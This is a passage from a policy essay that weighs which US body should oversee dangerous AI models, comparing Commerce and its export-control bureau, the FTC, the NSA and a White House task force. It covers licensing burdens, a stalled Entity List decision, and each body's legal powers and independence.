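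Licensing access to models could also create far more work for BIS than licensing chips, because a chip exporter makes a limited number of shipments. BIS could handle licences for approved organisations, but requiring licences for a model's ordinary users would amount to a ban unless BIS wrote general exceptions.

BIS may have paused additions to the Entity List for a reason other than a lack of staff. The pause dates from October 2025, the month Trump and China's President Xi agreed to a trade truce. The timing fits a decision to avoid angering China, but does not prove one. If that was the reason, a larger budget would not by itself restart the listings.

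The process for making these listings shows how the department that runs it can delay a decision it would lose. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides on new entries by majority vote. By Bessent's account, three of the five supported listing Megaspeed. But Commerce chairs the committee, and BIS publishes the list. If the dispute went on for months despite that majority, either nobody forced a vote or Commerce did not carry out the result.

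### Which agency should lead

Commerce can already impose binding requirements on a company, at least when an export is involved, while Clayton's force has to persuade companies to cooperate or get another agency to act. Commerce also houses the government's civilian testing centre, and its staff deal with chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers every day. Companies may share more with a department that knows their business than with an intelligence agency.

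Commerce's legal power is limited, however. The Secretary could restrict a German bank's access to a model but not an American bank's, even if the model was equally dangerous at both. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States, so a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one might face a case for deception. But the FTC usually acts after something has gone wrong, and Congress did not design it to assess cyberweapons.

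The NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks makes it a good judge of some risks. But it would be a poor coordinator, because its expertise is narrow and it has no general power to regulate companies. The American AI Security Act would divide the work between the NSA and Commerce.

A White House group can make the Pentagon, the Treasury and Commerce resolve a dispute, which no single department can do. When officials gave different reasons for restricting Anthropic's models in June, a single coordinator could have settled on one account of the problem before anyone called Amodei.

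The disadvantage is that a President can create such a group with a social media post and end it just as easily. The Hindustan Times reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who helped write the Great American AI Act, told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Congress can also question a department's officials, as it did Kessler, more easily than a President's personal advisers. This matters less for Clayton, who holds a Senate-confirmed post, than for disputes that Wiles settles in private.

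None of these candidates is independent of the President, who can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and his chief of staff at will. Moving the work to the White House also does not guarantee independence from the industry. Kupor, who leads the force's work on critical infrastructure, was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

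Clayton has cited risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve as examples for AI. Besides dialogue, both agencies rely on the powers Congress gave them to examine and punish firms, and on the fixed terms it gave their members. Copying their methods without those powers would leave AI developers free to ignore the examiner.

Under the laws in force in December 2026, the Secretary is best suited to run export decisions, with deadlines and a right for other departments to appeal his decisions. He is less suited to decide how dangerous a model is, because he also has to promote American AI abroad. The testing centre or the NSA could make that finding and send it to all the departments at the same time, so he could not quietly set it aside. Disputes between departments would still end up with the President, reaching him in writing within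 90 days under the 1995 order.
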